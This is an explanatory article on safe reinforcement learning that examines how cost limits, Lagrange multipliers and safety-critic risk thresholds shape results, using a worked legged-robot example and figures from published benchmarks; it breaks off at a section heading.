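# Safety thresholds in reinforcement learning: why results depend on their tuning, and methods that do without them

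## Constrained reinforcement learning and the numbers its designer must choose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors do harm, such as a walking robot falling over or a mechanical hand crushing what it holds. Most methods measure the harm separately from the reward and put a limit on it. The designer has to choose a number for that limit, usually before anyone knows what limits the task permits.

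### Return, cost and the constrained problem

An agent follows a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, averaged over chance:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Return measures how well the policy does its task. The cost $c(s,a)$ is a signal, separate from the reward, that records unsafe events. In the simplest case it equals 1 at a step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The same discounted sum, with $c$ in place of $r$, gives the expected accumulated cost $J_c(\pi)$.

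A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the two together. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost limit $d$. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) states the problem in its usual form:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

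In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a bound on expected accumulated cost the most widely adopted approach in the field. Much of the case for it comes from Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that engineers in other fields already write safety requirements as limits, and that a description of the task should be kept separate from a description of its dangers. They also considered the objection that a designer who can write a wrong reward can write a wrong cost function too, so constraints may only move the problem. They answered, partly as conjecture, that a rule such as not striking a human carries over from task to task, and that designers can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn rewards. This answer covers the cost signal but doesn't explain where the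 limit $d$ comes from.

### Three ways of crossing a room

Suppose a legged robot carries parcels across a room and can walk in three ways. The slow gait has a return of 4 and a cost of 0.02, the medium gait 8 and 0.10, and the fast gait 10 and 0.30. The cost signal is 1 when the robot falls, and a fall ends the episode (one attempt at the task). The accumulated cost is then essentially the discounted probability of failure, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out. If we ignore the discount, the robot falls in three out of ten episodes when it uses the fast gait. The robot may also mix its gaits by drawing one at random, with fixed odds, at the start of each episode. The return and cost of a mixture are weighted averages of the returns and costs of its gaits.

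A cost limit cuts into this set of policies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced an early algorithm for the problem, defines the feasible set as

$$\Pi_C=\{\pi\in\Pi : J_c(\pi)\le d\}$$

and looks for the highest return inside it. Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies under consideration. With $d=0.20$ the fast gait drops out, whatever its return, and so does every mixture with too large a share of it. Among the pure gaits that remain, medium is the best, with a return of 8. But an even mixture of medium and fast costs exactly 0.20 and returns 9, so the optimum is a coin toss. This is a general feature of CMDPs: *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that a deterministic optimal policy may not exist, which is why the theory works with randomised ones.

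The constraint holds only on average, so the coin-toss policy satisfies it even though in half of its episodes the robot walks in a way that has a 30 per cent chance of a fall. Kushwaha and colleagues list stricter constraints. A designer can require the torque in a joint to stay below its maximum at every step, or can bound the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Expected cost remains the common choice in research and has the best-developed theory.

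On a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical, the slow gait is at the lower left. The line from slow to medium gains 4 units of return for 0.08 of cost, a slope of 50. The line from medium to fast is much flatter, gaining 2 units for 0.20, a slope of 10. These two segments, including their endpoints, are the Pareto front.

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and strictly better on one of them. The front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. None of the three gaits dominates another, because a gait with a higher return also has a higher cost. But medium dominates a mixture in which the robot walks fast in two episodes out of seven and slowly in the rest. The mixture has the same cost as medium, 0.10, but a lower return, about 5.7.

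If randomised policies are allowed, the front of a CMDP always bends this way or runs straight, because return and cost are both linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Kushwaha and colleagues use the same linearity to write small CMDPs as linear programs, which a computer can solve exactly when the environment's dynamics are known. They describe the constraint as a way of picking one point on the front. In the example, $d$ is a vertical line, and the solution is where it meets the front.

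### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

A learning algorithm cannot list all feasible policies and pick the best one, so most algorithms turn the constraint into a price. Honari (2024), in *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on safe learning with fewer settings to tune, gives the standard construction. With $d$ for the limit, the Lagrangian is

$$\min_{\nu\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; L(\pi,\nu)=J_r(\pi)-\nu\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

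where $\nu$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm improves the policy's parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network) and adjusts $\nu$ in turn:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta J_r-\nu\,\nabla_\theta J_c\big)$$

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\beta_\nu\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

The policy update changes the policy to increase reward minus $\nu$ times cost. The multiplier update raises $\nu$ when the policy's cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under the limit, but never below zero. The learning rates $\beta_\theta$ and $\beta_\nu$ set the size of each step. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, cautions that such updates are an idealised template, since practical algorithms use sampled estimates and often change the objective or the schedule.

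In the robot example with $d=0.20$, $\nu$ starts at zero, so cost carries no penalty and the robot learns to walk fast. Its cost of 0.30 exceeds the limit by 0.10, so $\nu$ rises at each update. The fast gait has a penalized return of $10-0.30\nu$ and the medium gait $8-0.10\nu$, which are equal at $\nu=10$. Once $\nu$ passes 10, the robot switches to the medium gait. Its cost is then 0.10 under the limit, so $\nu$ falls until the robot switches back. Averaged over many such swings, the robot's behavior is the even mixture of the two gaits, which is optimal. But a run that stops at an arbitrary point ends with only one of the gaits, which either breaks the limit or gives up some return.

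Neural networks change their behaviour gradually, so real swings are milder than this, but the tendency remains. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the multiplier's objective. For a fixed policy, that objective is linear in the multiplier, so the exact solution jumps from one extreme to the other, and the penalty stays at zero until the mean cost passes the limit. When cost estimates arrive late, the penalty lags behind the policy. Engineers can damp the response with a standard PID controller, which responds to an error's trend and history as well as its current size, but someone has to tune the controller's gains.

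Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the penalty for violating the constraint. A high value at the optimum means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost. The method adjusts the multiplier automatically, but the designer must set the cost limit $d$ that drives it, and the method gives no guidance on what value to choose.

### Judging single actions with a safety critic

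A cost limit applies to a policy as a whole. Another family of methods steps in earlier, at the moment when the agent is about to act. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a safety critic, a learned function $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure after action $a$ in state $s$. Their method needs only a label, $I(s)$, which equals 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Failure ends the episode. The critic satisfies a Bellman equation, that is, one which expresses the value now through the value one step later:

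$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. If the robot has already fallen, the value is 1. Otherwise, it is the critic's value for the next step, averaged over the possible outcomes and multiplied by the safety discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. To train the critic, the algorithm takes recorded transitions, computes the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, and moves the current estimate towards the result. Because of the discount, the output is not a plain probability. At $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.6$, which Honari uses in experiments with a similar critic, a fall that is certain to come in three steps gets a value of 0.216 rather than 1.

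The agent then compares the critic's value with a risk threshold $\varepsilon$. In the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, it draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those with an estimated risk above $\varepsilon$ and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. This filter directly narrows the policy search space (the set of policies the learning algorithm may consider), whereas a multiplier only penalizes part of that space.

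In one test by Srinivasan and colleagues, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ it took the detour, and at $\varepsilon=0.2$ it went straight between the pits, consistently over several trials. Srinivasan and colleagues present $\varepsilon$ as a useful way to adjust the agent's behavior, but this also means that the agent's route depends on the value the designer chooses.

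### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

By now several quantities have appeared that people might all call "the safety threshold".

The physical limit is part of the cost signal $c$ and has a physical unit. In one of Honari's simulated tasks, a robot hand must turn an egg without dropping it or pressing on it with more than 20 newtons. In another, a humanoid must not exceed a certain speed. The limit only determines when $c$ switches from 0 to 1.

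The cost limit $d$ applies to the total cost. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25. In their speed tasks, the cost is 1 at every step above the speed limit, so a robot can break the speed limit on 24 steps in an episode and still count as safe. "The constraint" in their results therefore means the limit on total cost, not the speed limit.

The risk threshold $\varepsilon$ is a value of the safety critic, between 0 and 1. It limits the risk of each action, whereas $d$ limits the expected cost averaged over episodes. Suppose a robot needs a manoeuvre with a 30 per cent chance of a fall in one episode out of a hundred. The manoeuvre adds only 0.003 to the expected cost, which hardly matters under a cost limit of 0.10, but a filter with $\varepsilon=0.10$ forbids it every time (ignoring discounting). Papers also use the symbol $\varepsilon$ in different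 ways. Honari writes the CMDP constraint as $J_c\le\varepsilon$, where $J_c$ is the average value of the safety critic, so his $\varepsilon$ plays the role of $d$ on the critic's scale. Srinivasan and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ both to reject single actions and in a Lagrangian term with a multiplier $\nu$, so their algorithm contains two of the four numbers.

A penalty weight $w$, or its self-adjusting version $\nu$, sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth. A designer who doubles every reward has to double $w$ to keep the same trade-off, while $d$ and the 20 newtons stay the same. The weight does not set an acceptable number of falls, and Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties because nobody can work out the right weight from the safety requirement before running the algorithm.

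### Requirements and tuned values

Some of these numbers express a requirement that exists whether or not anyone trains an agent. For example, an egg breaks at a certain force, and a hospital may decide that a treatment policy must not lead to a critical failure in more than a given share of patients. The hospital's number is a cost limit with a clear meaning. Ray and colleagues describe this kind of number when they write that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and the cost limit is supposed to mark that point. Yet in the same paper they call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that training does not learn, and their benchmark, Safety Gym, leaves it to the designer.

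In the experiments, the numbers often look more like settings than requirements. Tomilin and colleagues apply the same limit of 25 to all eight of their tasks, although the cost in some of them is a count of unsafe steps and in the height task it grows with the distance above a permitted height. The limit is a reasonable yardstick for comparing algorithms, but it can hardly be the acceptable level for eight different dangers. Honari tuned $\varepsilon$ for the methods he compared to 0.4 for the humanoid, 0.6 for a robot that closes a drawer and 0.5 for three other tasks, though presumably nobody would accept a humanoid that fails at a rate of 40 per cent. Srinivasan and colleagues say that $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ depend on the task and the environment. They tune both in a pre-training environment that tolerates failures, because trying out values on the real task would be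 unsafe.

One way to tell the two kinds apart is to change the algorithm and see whether the number has to change too. The 20 newtons would stay the same, whereas the starting value of $\nu$ that Honari used for the egg task was 100 with one Lagrangian method and 1 with another. A requirement can also become a number that needs tuning. "At most one fall in a hundred episodes" is a requirement, but once a designer has to express it on the scale of a discounted, imperfect critic, they have to find a value that works by trial.

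### Safety after training and during it

Researchers measure safety both during training and after it. The cost of the final policy is what a user of the finished system would experience. Tomilin and colleagues train for 500 million steps, then run 128 evaluation episodes, and repeat the procedure with ten random seeds. They add up cost without a discount, although their formal definition has one. The difference matters when comparing limits between papers, because a policy with a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of at most 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, however long the episode, while the plain sum keeps growing.

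Violations during training affect the robot and its surroundings. To measure them, Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. Multiplying this rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode, which can be compared with $d$. Suppose the parcel robot trains for 10,000 episodes, the first 2,000 with the fast gait and the rest with the slow one. Its final policy has a cost of 0.02 per episode, but the robot falls about 760 times during training, or 0.076 times per episode. With $d=0.05$, the final policy meets the limit, but the average over training exceeds it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses: a very long run can average out a bad start, and wildly varying costs can produce the same rate as steady ones.

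Their results show how far the measures can diverge. On 18 environments, a Lagrangian version of PPO (a widely used learning algorithm) ended with a return of 0.24, a constraint violation of 0.026 and a cost rate of 0.245, on a scale where unconstrained training scores 1. Comparing the violation with the cost rate is a little unfair to the method, because the violation includes only cost above $d$ and the cost rate includes all of it.

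Srinivasan and colleagues count only the failures that occur while the agent learns its target task. Their four-legged robot fell in around 5 per cent of cases with the safety critic, and about three times as often without it. Excluding failures in pre-training is fair only if the pre-training environment is harmless.

The choice of $d$ also affects how researchers rank the results. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, and compare return and cost rate only among those that meet it. With $d=0.10$, this rule ranks the fast gait below the slow one, although neither Pareto-dominates the other. With $d=0.30$, both gaits meet the limit, so the rule no longer ranks the fast gait below the slow one.

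## How the choice of cost limit changes the result

The main objection to a cost limit is that it makes the result of training fragile. The argument has three premises, for which the evidence is uneven: the result depends strongly on the limit, nobody knows the right limit before training, and a designer can find it only by training repeatedly with different values, which may itself do harm. If all three hold, a bad guess produces a useless or unsafe agent, and correcting the guess requires more unsafe training.

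### What a looser limit buys

The parcel robot has a slow gait (return 4, cost 0.02), a medium gait (return 8, cost 0.10) and a fast gait (return 10, cost 0.30). Simple arithmetic on these figures gives the best return at each cost limit.

| Cost limit $d$ | Best policy | Return | Optimal multiplier $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none qualifies | – | grows without bound |
| 0.05 | slow in 5 episodes out of 8, otherwise medium | 5.5 | 50 |
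| 0.10 | medium | 8 | anything from 10 to 50 |
| 0.20 | medium and fast in equal shares | 9 | 10 |
| 0.40 | fast | 10 | 0 |

Along the Pareto front, as the cost increases from 0.02 to 0.10, the return rises by 0.5 for each extra 0.01 of cost. From 0.10 to 0.30, it rises by only 0.1 for each extra 0.01. Raising the cost limit above 0.30 does not increase the return further.

The optimal Lagrange multiplier is this exchange rate: 0.5 of return for 0.01 of cost is 50 per unit. To see why, fix $\nu$ and let the robot choose the gait that maximises the Lagrangian. The result is

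$$g(\nu)=\max\big(4-0.02\nu,\;8-0.10\nu,\;10-0.30\nu\big)+\nu d$$

For any $\nu\ge 0$, $g(\nu)$ is at least as large as the best return under the limit, and the two are equal at the optimal multiplier. At $d=0.20$, $g$ is 10 for $\nu=0$, 9 for $\nu=10$ and 13 for $\nu=50$. The minimum is 9, the return of the even mixture, so the optimal multiplier is 10. Raising $d$ by 0.01 raises the best return by 0.1, because only the term $\nu d$ changes. The front has a corner at a cost of 0.10. If the designer sets the limit there, loosening it gains return at a rate of 10 and tightening it loses return at a rate of 50, so every multiplier from 10 to 50 is optimal.

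The effect of a wrong limit therefore depends on where the limit lies. If the designer intended 0.10, setting the limit to 0.05 lowers the return by 2.5, while setting it to 0.15 raises the return by 0.5 but makes the robot fall 50% more often. The designer can tell from the converged multiplier which of these regions the limit is in, but only after a training run.

No policy meets a limit below 0.02. With $d=0.01$, even the slow gait exceeds the limit by 0.01, so every update raises $\nu$. The robot switches from the fast gait to the medium gait when $\nu$ passes 10, and to the slow gait when $\nu$ passes 50. After that, $\nu$ keeps rising but the gait stays the same. A limit of zero has the same effect on this robot, even though it sounds like the natural choice for falls.

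An infeasible limit can do more harm when the policy is a neural network than it does in the example, where the robot at least ends up with its safest gait. With a multiplier of 1000, the reward hardly affects the direction of the update, and the multiplier amplifies any noise in the cost estimate a thousandfold. The updates also become very large unless the algorithm rescales them.

### One limit for many tasks

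Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained agents on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In three tasks, a simulated body runs forward, with a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot has to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons, with a cost of 1 for each collision. The cost limits were higher for harder tasks: 5 for running, 20 for the goal task, 35 for pushing and 40 for the buttons. In a separate test, they set the cost limit to 20 for all six tasks. The table shows the results for Lagrangian PPO, which learned from the true costs. It leaves out the goal task because its limit was 20 in both tests.

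| Task | Own limit | Return | Cost | Return at limit 20 | Cost at limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2619 | 4.82 | 2803 | 20.78 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3057 | 4.88 | 3075 | 19.54 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5876 | 5.03 | 6248 | 19.68 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.17 | 1.81 | 19.82 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.25 | 2.62 | 18.50 |

The return fell by 62 per cent on Push and by 71 per cent on Button. Li, Ruan and Geng call this a performance collapse and warn that tight limits make complex tasks infeasible. But the agents met the limit in both tasks, so a limit of 20 was feasible but greatly reduced the return, as does a limit on the steep part of the parcel robot's front.

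The running tasks show the opposite. When the limit was raised from 5 to 20, the agents used almost all of the extra allowance and spent about four times as long above the speed limit, but their return rose by only 7, 0.6 and 6 per cent. The comparison covers only two limits per task, and the results at the uniform limit have no error bars, but differences as large as those on Push and Button are unlikely to be noise.

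The limit also changed the comparison between algorithms. On Push, the method that Li, Ruan and Geng propose was well behind Lagrangian PPO at a limit of 35 (3.20 against 4.77) but level with it at 20 (1.77 against 1.81). On Button, the two were nearly level at 40 (8.73 against 8.96), but the proposed method was behind at 20 (1.78 against 2.62). Li, Ruan and Geng conclude that the uniform limit of 20 makes the methods indistinguishable, which matches the results on Push better than those on Button.

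A fixed limit is also harder to meet when the task gets harder. Tomilin and colleagues kept their limit at 25 across three difficulty levels. CRPO, an algorithm that improves reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise, met the limit on 75 per cent of the tasks at the easiest level and 38 per cent at the hardest. Lagrangian PPO met it on every task at the two harder levels, but did not have the highest reward among the safe agents on any of them. Tomilin and colleagues note that the limit is adjustable and that tightening or loosening it changes the difficulty of the task. A claim that an algorithm solves one of these tasks safely therefore means little unless the limit is stated.

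### Several limits for one task

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *OmniPiano*, varying only the cost limit for four simulated robot hands playing a piano. The piece lasts 720 time steps, and cost accrues whenever the motors together draw more power than a reference value. The limits were 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 per episode. At each limit, they trained CPO (the early method from *Constrained Policy Optimization*) and CUP (Conservative Update Policy) for 5 million steps with three random seeds. They scored the playing with F1, which is high only if the hands press most of the required keys and few wrong ones.

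With CPO, the two strict limits gave lower reward and lower F1 than the two loose ones. With CUP there was no steady trend, and the loosest limit gave the lowest final F1. The CUP result seems odd, because a looser limit still allows every policy that met the stricter one, so it can't reduce the best achievable return. The difference between F1 and return could explain it, but the learning process and chance are more likely explanations. On their own tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval for such scores extended about 40 per cent of the mean to either side with three seeds, and about 22 per cent with five. The three seeds used for each limit here are hardly enough to establish the order of the four limits.

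On the piano task, both algorithms ended with average costs above the strictest limit, 4.32. A policy that meets this limit probably exists, since hands that barely moved would presumably draw little power, but it may play almost nothing. The agents had not learned such a policy in 5 million steps. A designer cannot easily tell from the training curve whether a limit is impossible to meet or the agent has not learned to meet it, because in both cases the cost stays above the limit and a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising.

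The result also depends on what the cost measures. When Xu and colleagues limited power, CPO and a version of CRPO lost reward relative to unconstrained PPO. When they limited the range of the finger joints instead, both methods reduced the cost without losing reward or F1 relative to unconstrained PPO. Pressing keys takes power, but a finger can often reach the same key with its joints at different angles.

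Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained a simulated car to join a motorway, using cost limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. Large limits made training unstable and average cost much higher, while small ones slowed learning. The reward changed only slightly, and both reward and cost were best at 0.01. The researchers infer that a designer can tune the limit for safety alone.

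However, their car also has a planner that predicts where each chosen action would lead and replaces actions that it expects to end in a collision. In dense traffic, the constraint alone reduced the average cost from 0.44 to 0.23, and adding the planner reduced it to 0.02. Because the planner had already removed most of the dangerous actions, there may have been little cost left to trade against reward by changing the limit. The result also conflicts with the system's purpose, which is to derive the limit from the passenger's appetite for risk and the density of traffic. If one limit is best for both cost and reward, there is no reason to adjust it to the passenger's preference.

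The return depends strongly on the cost limit when safety and the task compete for the same thing, such as motor power or room to move between obstacles, but can depend on it only slightly when they don't.

### Algorithms that can meet any limit

Some evidence seems to contradict the charge of fragility entirely. The papers that introduced CUP and FOCOPS report success at several limits; FOCOPS is an algorithm that restricts how far each update may move the policy. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of their algorithms and found that the cost of Lagrangian PPO, its PID variant and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit in most configurations. In the table above, Lagrangian PPO ended with a cost near 5 when the limit was 5 and near 20 when it was 20.

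These results show that a designer need not retune the algorithm for each new limit, which answers one complaint about constrained methods. But if an algorithm can track any limit, the outcome depends directly on the limit chosen. If the agent always uses its full allowance, its final cost equals $d$, so any error in $d$ causes an equal error in the cost. On the parcel robot, a perfect algorithm achieves a return of 5.5 at $d=0.05$ and 9 at $d=0.20$. Both solutions are correct for their limits, and the designer still has to choose between those limits.

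A poor return can come from settings other than the cost limit. In the same sweep, Tomilin and colleagues changed only PPO's clipping parameter, which restricts how much the policy may change in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1 in their box-pushing task. The reward of Lagrangian PPO, its PID variant and P3O (a method with a growing penalty) rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A designer who saw the lower figure might have loosened the limit, and accepted more collisions, to fix a problem caused by the clipping parameter.

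### Swings of the multiplier

The multiplier's swings make the result depend on when training stops as well as on the limit. The swings last longer when the policy responds late. Suppose the parcel robot has a limit of 0.20 and needs 50 updates to change its gait after $\nu$ passes 10. Each update changes $\nu$ by 0.1, so $\nu$ climbs to 15 before the robot slows down. $\nu$ then takes 50 updates to fall back to 10, and the robot keeps walking slowly for another 50, until $\nu$ reaches 5. The robot therefore spends 100 updates in each gait.

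Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a problem of control engineering. The ordinary multiplier update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. Their version uses three terms:

$$\nu=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e+K_I\,I+K_D\,D\big),\qquad e=J_c-d$$

Here $I$ is the running sum of the errors and $D$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P=K_D=0$ this is the ordinary update. The proportional term $K_P\,e$ adjusts the penalty directly from the current error, before the sum changes. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

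In the example with $K_I=1$, adding a proportional term with $K_P=20$ raises the penalty by 2 while the robot walks fast and lowers it by 2 while it walks at medium speed. The penalty then crosses 10 sooner in both directions, so the robot spends 60 updates in each gait instead of 100. A larger $K_P$ reduces this to 50, but no further, because of the robot's own delay. Real policies change gradually, so the proportional term can damp their swings as well as shorten them.

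In 2026, researchers applied active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to the multiplier. ADRC adds an observer, which is a small running model of how the cost should respond to the penalty. The observer treats every deviation from that model as a single disturbance, whether it comes from noise or from the policy's own learning. The controller then adjusts the penalty to cancel the estimated disturbance before a large error builds up. Researchers have to choose how fast the observer reacts, because a fast one also reacts to noise.

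Both controllers address the swings, but neither chooses the cost limit $d$. PID control also doesn't guarantee better compliance with the limit. At a limit of 25, Tomilin and colleagues found the PID variant safe on 79 per cent of their tasks across all levels, compared with 96 per cent for ordinary Lagrangian PPO. They describe the PID variant as less conservative, with slightly higher reward.

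### Whether the right limit is unknown

When the limit comes from outside the training process, like the hospital's maximum share of critical failures, the designer knows it in advance. Training can still show that the requirement is infeasible or that meeting it greatly reduces the return, but this is information about the task. If the hospital then loosens the limit because the return is poor, it has changed its safety requirement.

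Most of the limits in the experiments have no such origin. For the piano, Xu and colleagues set the limit to 0.02 times the number of time steps for costs that measure the size of a violation, and to 0.05 times for costs that count violations or measure their share. The first multiplier gives a limit of 14.4 for a piece of 720 steps, whatever the number of hands. With the same piece and the same limit, agents with four hands earned less reward and had more trouble reducing the cost than agents with two. Li, Ruan and Geng scale their limits with the difficulty of the task, which requires someone to have measured the difficulty first. In their speed tasks, Tomilin and colleagues set even the physical speed limit relative to the speed that an unconstrained agent reaches, so it depends on an earlier run.

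Li, Ruan and Geng offer a way round the problem for cases where people can recognise unsafe behaviour but can't put a number on it. People compare pairs of recorded episodes and label each episode safe or unsafe. From the answers the method learns a cost $\hat C(\tau)$ for a whole episode $\tau$, on a scale where the limit is always 0. The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in cost into a probability of preference:

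$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Labelling an episode $\tau$ amounts to comparing it with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, so the probability that $\tau$ is safe is $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$.

Such a model learns to rank episodes by cost better than it learns how much their costs differ. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit others, so a few episodes have very large costs. The model underestimates these costs, so its average is too low, and the constraint applies to that average. On the goal task, an agent trained with the standard model had a learned cost of 0.12, almost exactly at the learned limit. Its true cost was 26.97, against a true limit of 20, even though the cost model's predictions were correct for 85 per cent of episodes.

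To correct this, Li, Ruan and Geng add a margin $\delta$, which they call a dead zone. For episodes labelled unsafe, the training loss uses $\sigma(\hat C(\tau)-\delta)$ instead of $\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$, which pushes the estimated costs of those episodes further above the limit. With $\delta=1$, the true cost on the goal task was 18.50 and the return was 23.41, close to the return of 23.50 that Lagrangian PPO achieved with the true costs.

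The designer no longer specifies $d$, but the result now depends on $\delta$. On the goal task, the true cost was 27.46 with $\delta=0.1$, 18.50 with $\delta=1$ and 16.49 with $\delta=2$, while the return fell from 24.79 to 22.51 over the same range. The designer can tell that 1 was the best of these values only by knowing the true costs, which the method is meant to do without. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share in fresh labels. This should reduce the dependence on the starting value, though the figures suggest that it doesn't remove it. Another setting, the weight on a term that spreads out the learned costs, can lower the return more. At ten times the recommended weight, the final return dropped from 23.4 to 6.5.

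The labels in the robot experiments came from a program that knew the true cost and limit and answered 20,000 queries per run. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover an existing limit from labels, but they do not test whether people who judge robot episodes have a consistent limit in mind. When the program gave wrong preference answers 30 per cent of the time, the gap between the learned and true cost distributions on the goal task grew to about five times its original size.

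### What it costs to search for a limit

In simulation, repeated training takes only computing time, and less of it than a few years ago. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full comparison of hundreds of runs in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimate that the same work on Safety Gymnasium would have taken close to a year. With a simulator this fast, a designer can try a dozen cost limits, plot return against cost and choose a point on the curve. The objection that the search is itself unsafe doesn't apply there, because nobody gets hurt when a simulated robot falls.

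If the limit is near the strict end of the front, a small error in the simulator can make it impossible to meet on the real robot. Suppose the real floor is a little more slippery than the simulated one, so the slow gait has a cost of 0.03 instead of 0.02. A limit of 0.025 was feasible in simulation, but no policy meets it on the real floor. If the robot continues to learn there, its multiplier grows without bound.

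On real equipment, the search for a good limit causes harm, and a strict limit does not fully prevent it. A Lagrangian method usually starts with a small multiplier, so the agent breaks any limit until the penalty grows large enough. This early phase recurs each time the designer retrains the agent from scratch with a new limit. A filter on single actions can prevent some of the damage, as in the merging experiment of Li, Yuan and colleagues, where it reduced violations during training as well. But a filter needs its own rule for which actions are too dangerous.

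Even checking the result involves accidents. Estimating a fall rate of 0.02 to within 0.01 either way, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 750 episodes, during which the parcel robot will fall about 15 times. That may be acceptable for a parcel robot, but it isn't for a car or a hospital treatment, where the designer has to take the limit from a requirement or a simulator instead.

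## Why a risk threshold on a learned safety critic is hard to set

A filter on single actions can stop an accident before it happens, which a cost limit cannot. But with common settings, a robot can pass such a filter at every step and still be almost certain to fall within a hundred steps. The filter's risk threshold, $\varepsilon$, resembles a probability, so a designer who sets $\varepsilon=0.1$ might wrongly expect the robot to refuse any action with more than a one-in-ten chance of ending in a fall.

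### Pre-training, masking and fine-tuning

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, or SQRL. In its first phase, pre-training, the agent learns an easier version of the task in a setting where failures do little harm. Their simulated four-legged robot, for example, learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second before it had to walk at 0.4.

During pre-training, a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) improves the policy from recorded steps. SAC rewards randomness as well as return, so the agent tries many different actions, including unsafe ones. At regular intervals the agent also runs a few episodes with the filter switched on, and the algorithm updates the safety critic from these. The filter works by masking the policy:

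$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the policy picks among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic's values for them are 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A threshold of $\varepsilon=0.1$ excludes the first action, and renormalizing gives the other two probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In pre-training, SQRL favours allowed actions with values just below $\varepsilon$, because the critic learns most from them about where the boundary lies.

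The second phase, fine-tuning, moves the pre-trained policy and critic to the real task. The agent acts only through the mask. Its training objective has an extra term, $\nu\,(\varepsilon-Q_{\text{safe}})$, where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier. This term shifts the policy towards actions that the mask allows, so that it doesn't keep proposing blocked ones. In the experiments, when no candidate action passed the mask, the agent's fallback action usually steadied the robot but left it little chance to earn more reward in that episode.

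Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted failure probability stays below $\varepsilon$ throughout fine-tuning, under three assumptions that they make for the proof but not the experiments. The critic must be exact, the pre-training data must cover every state and action that the agent meets later, and any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above $\varepsilon$. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of tripping at any step violates the last assumption when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

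### Handing control to a second policy

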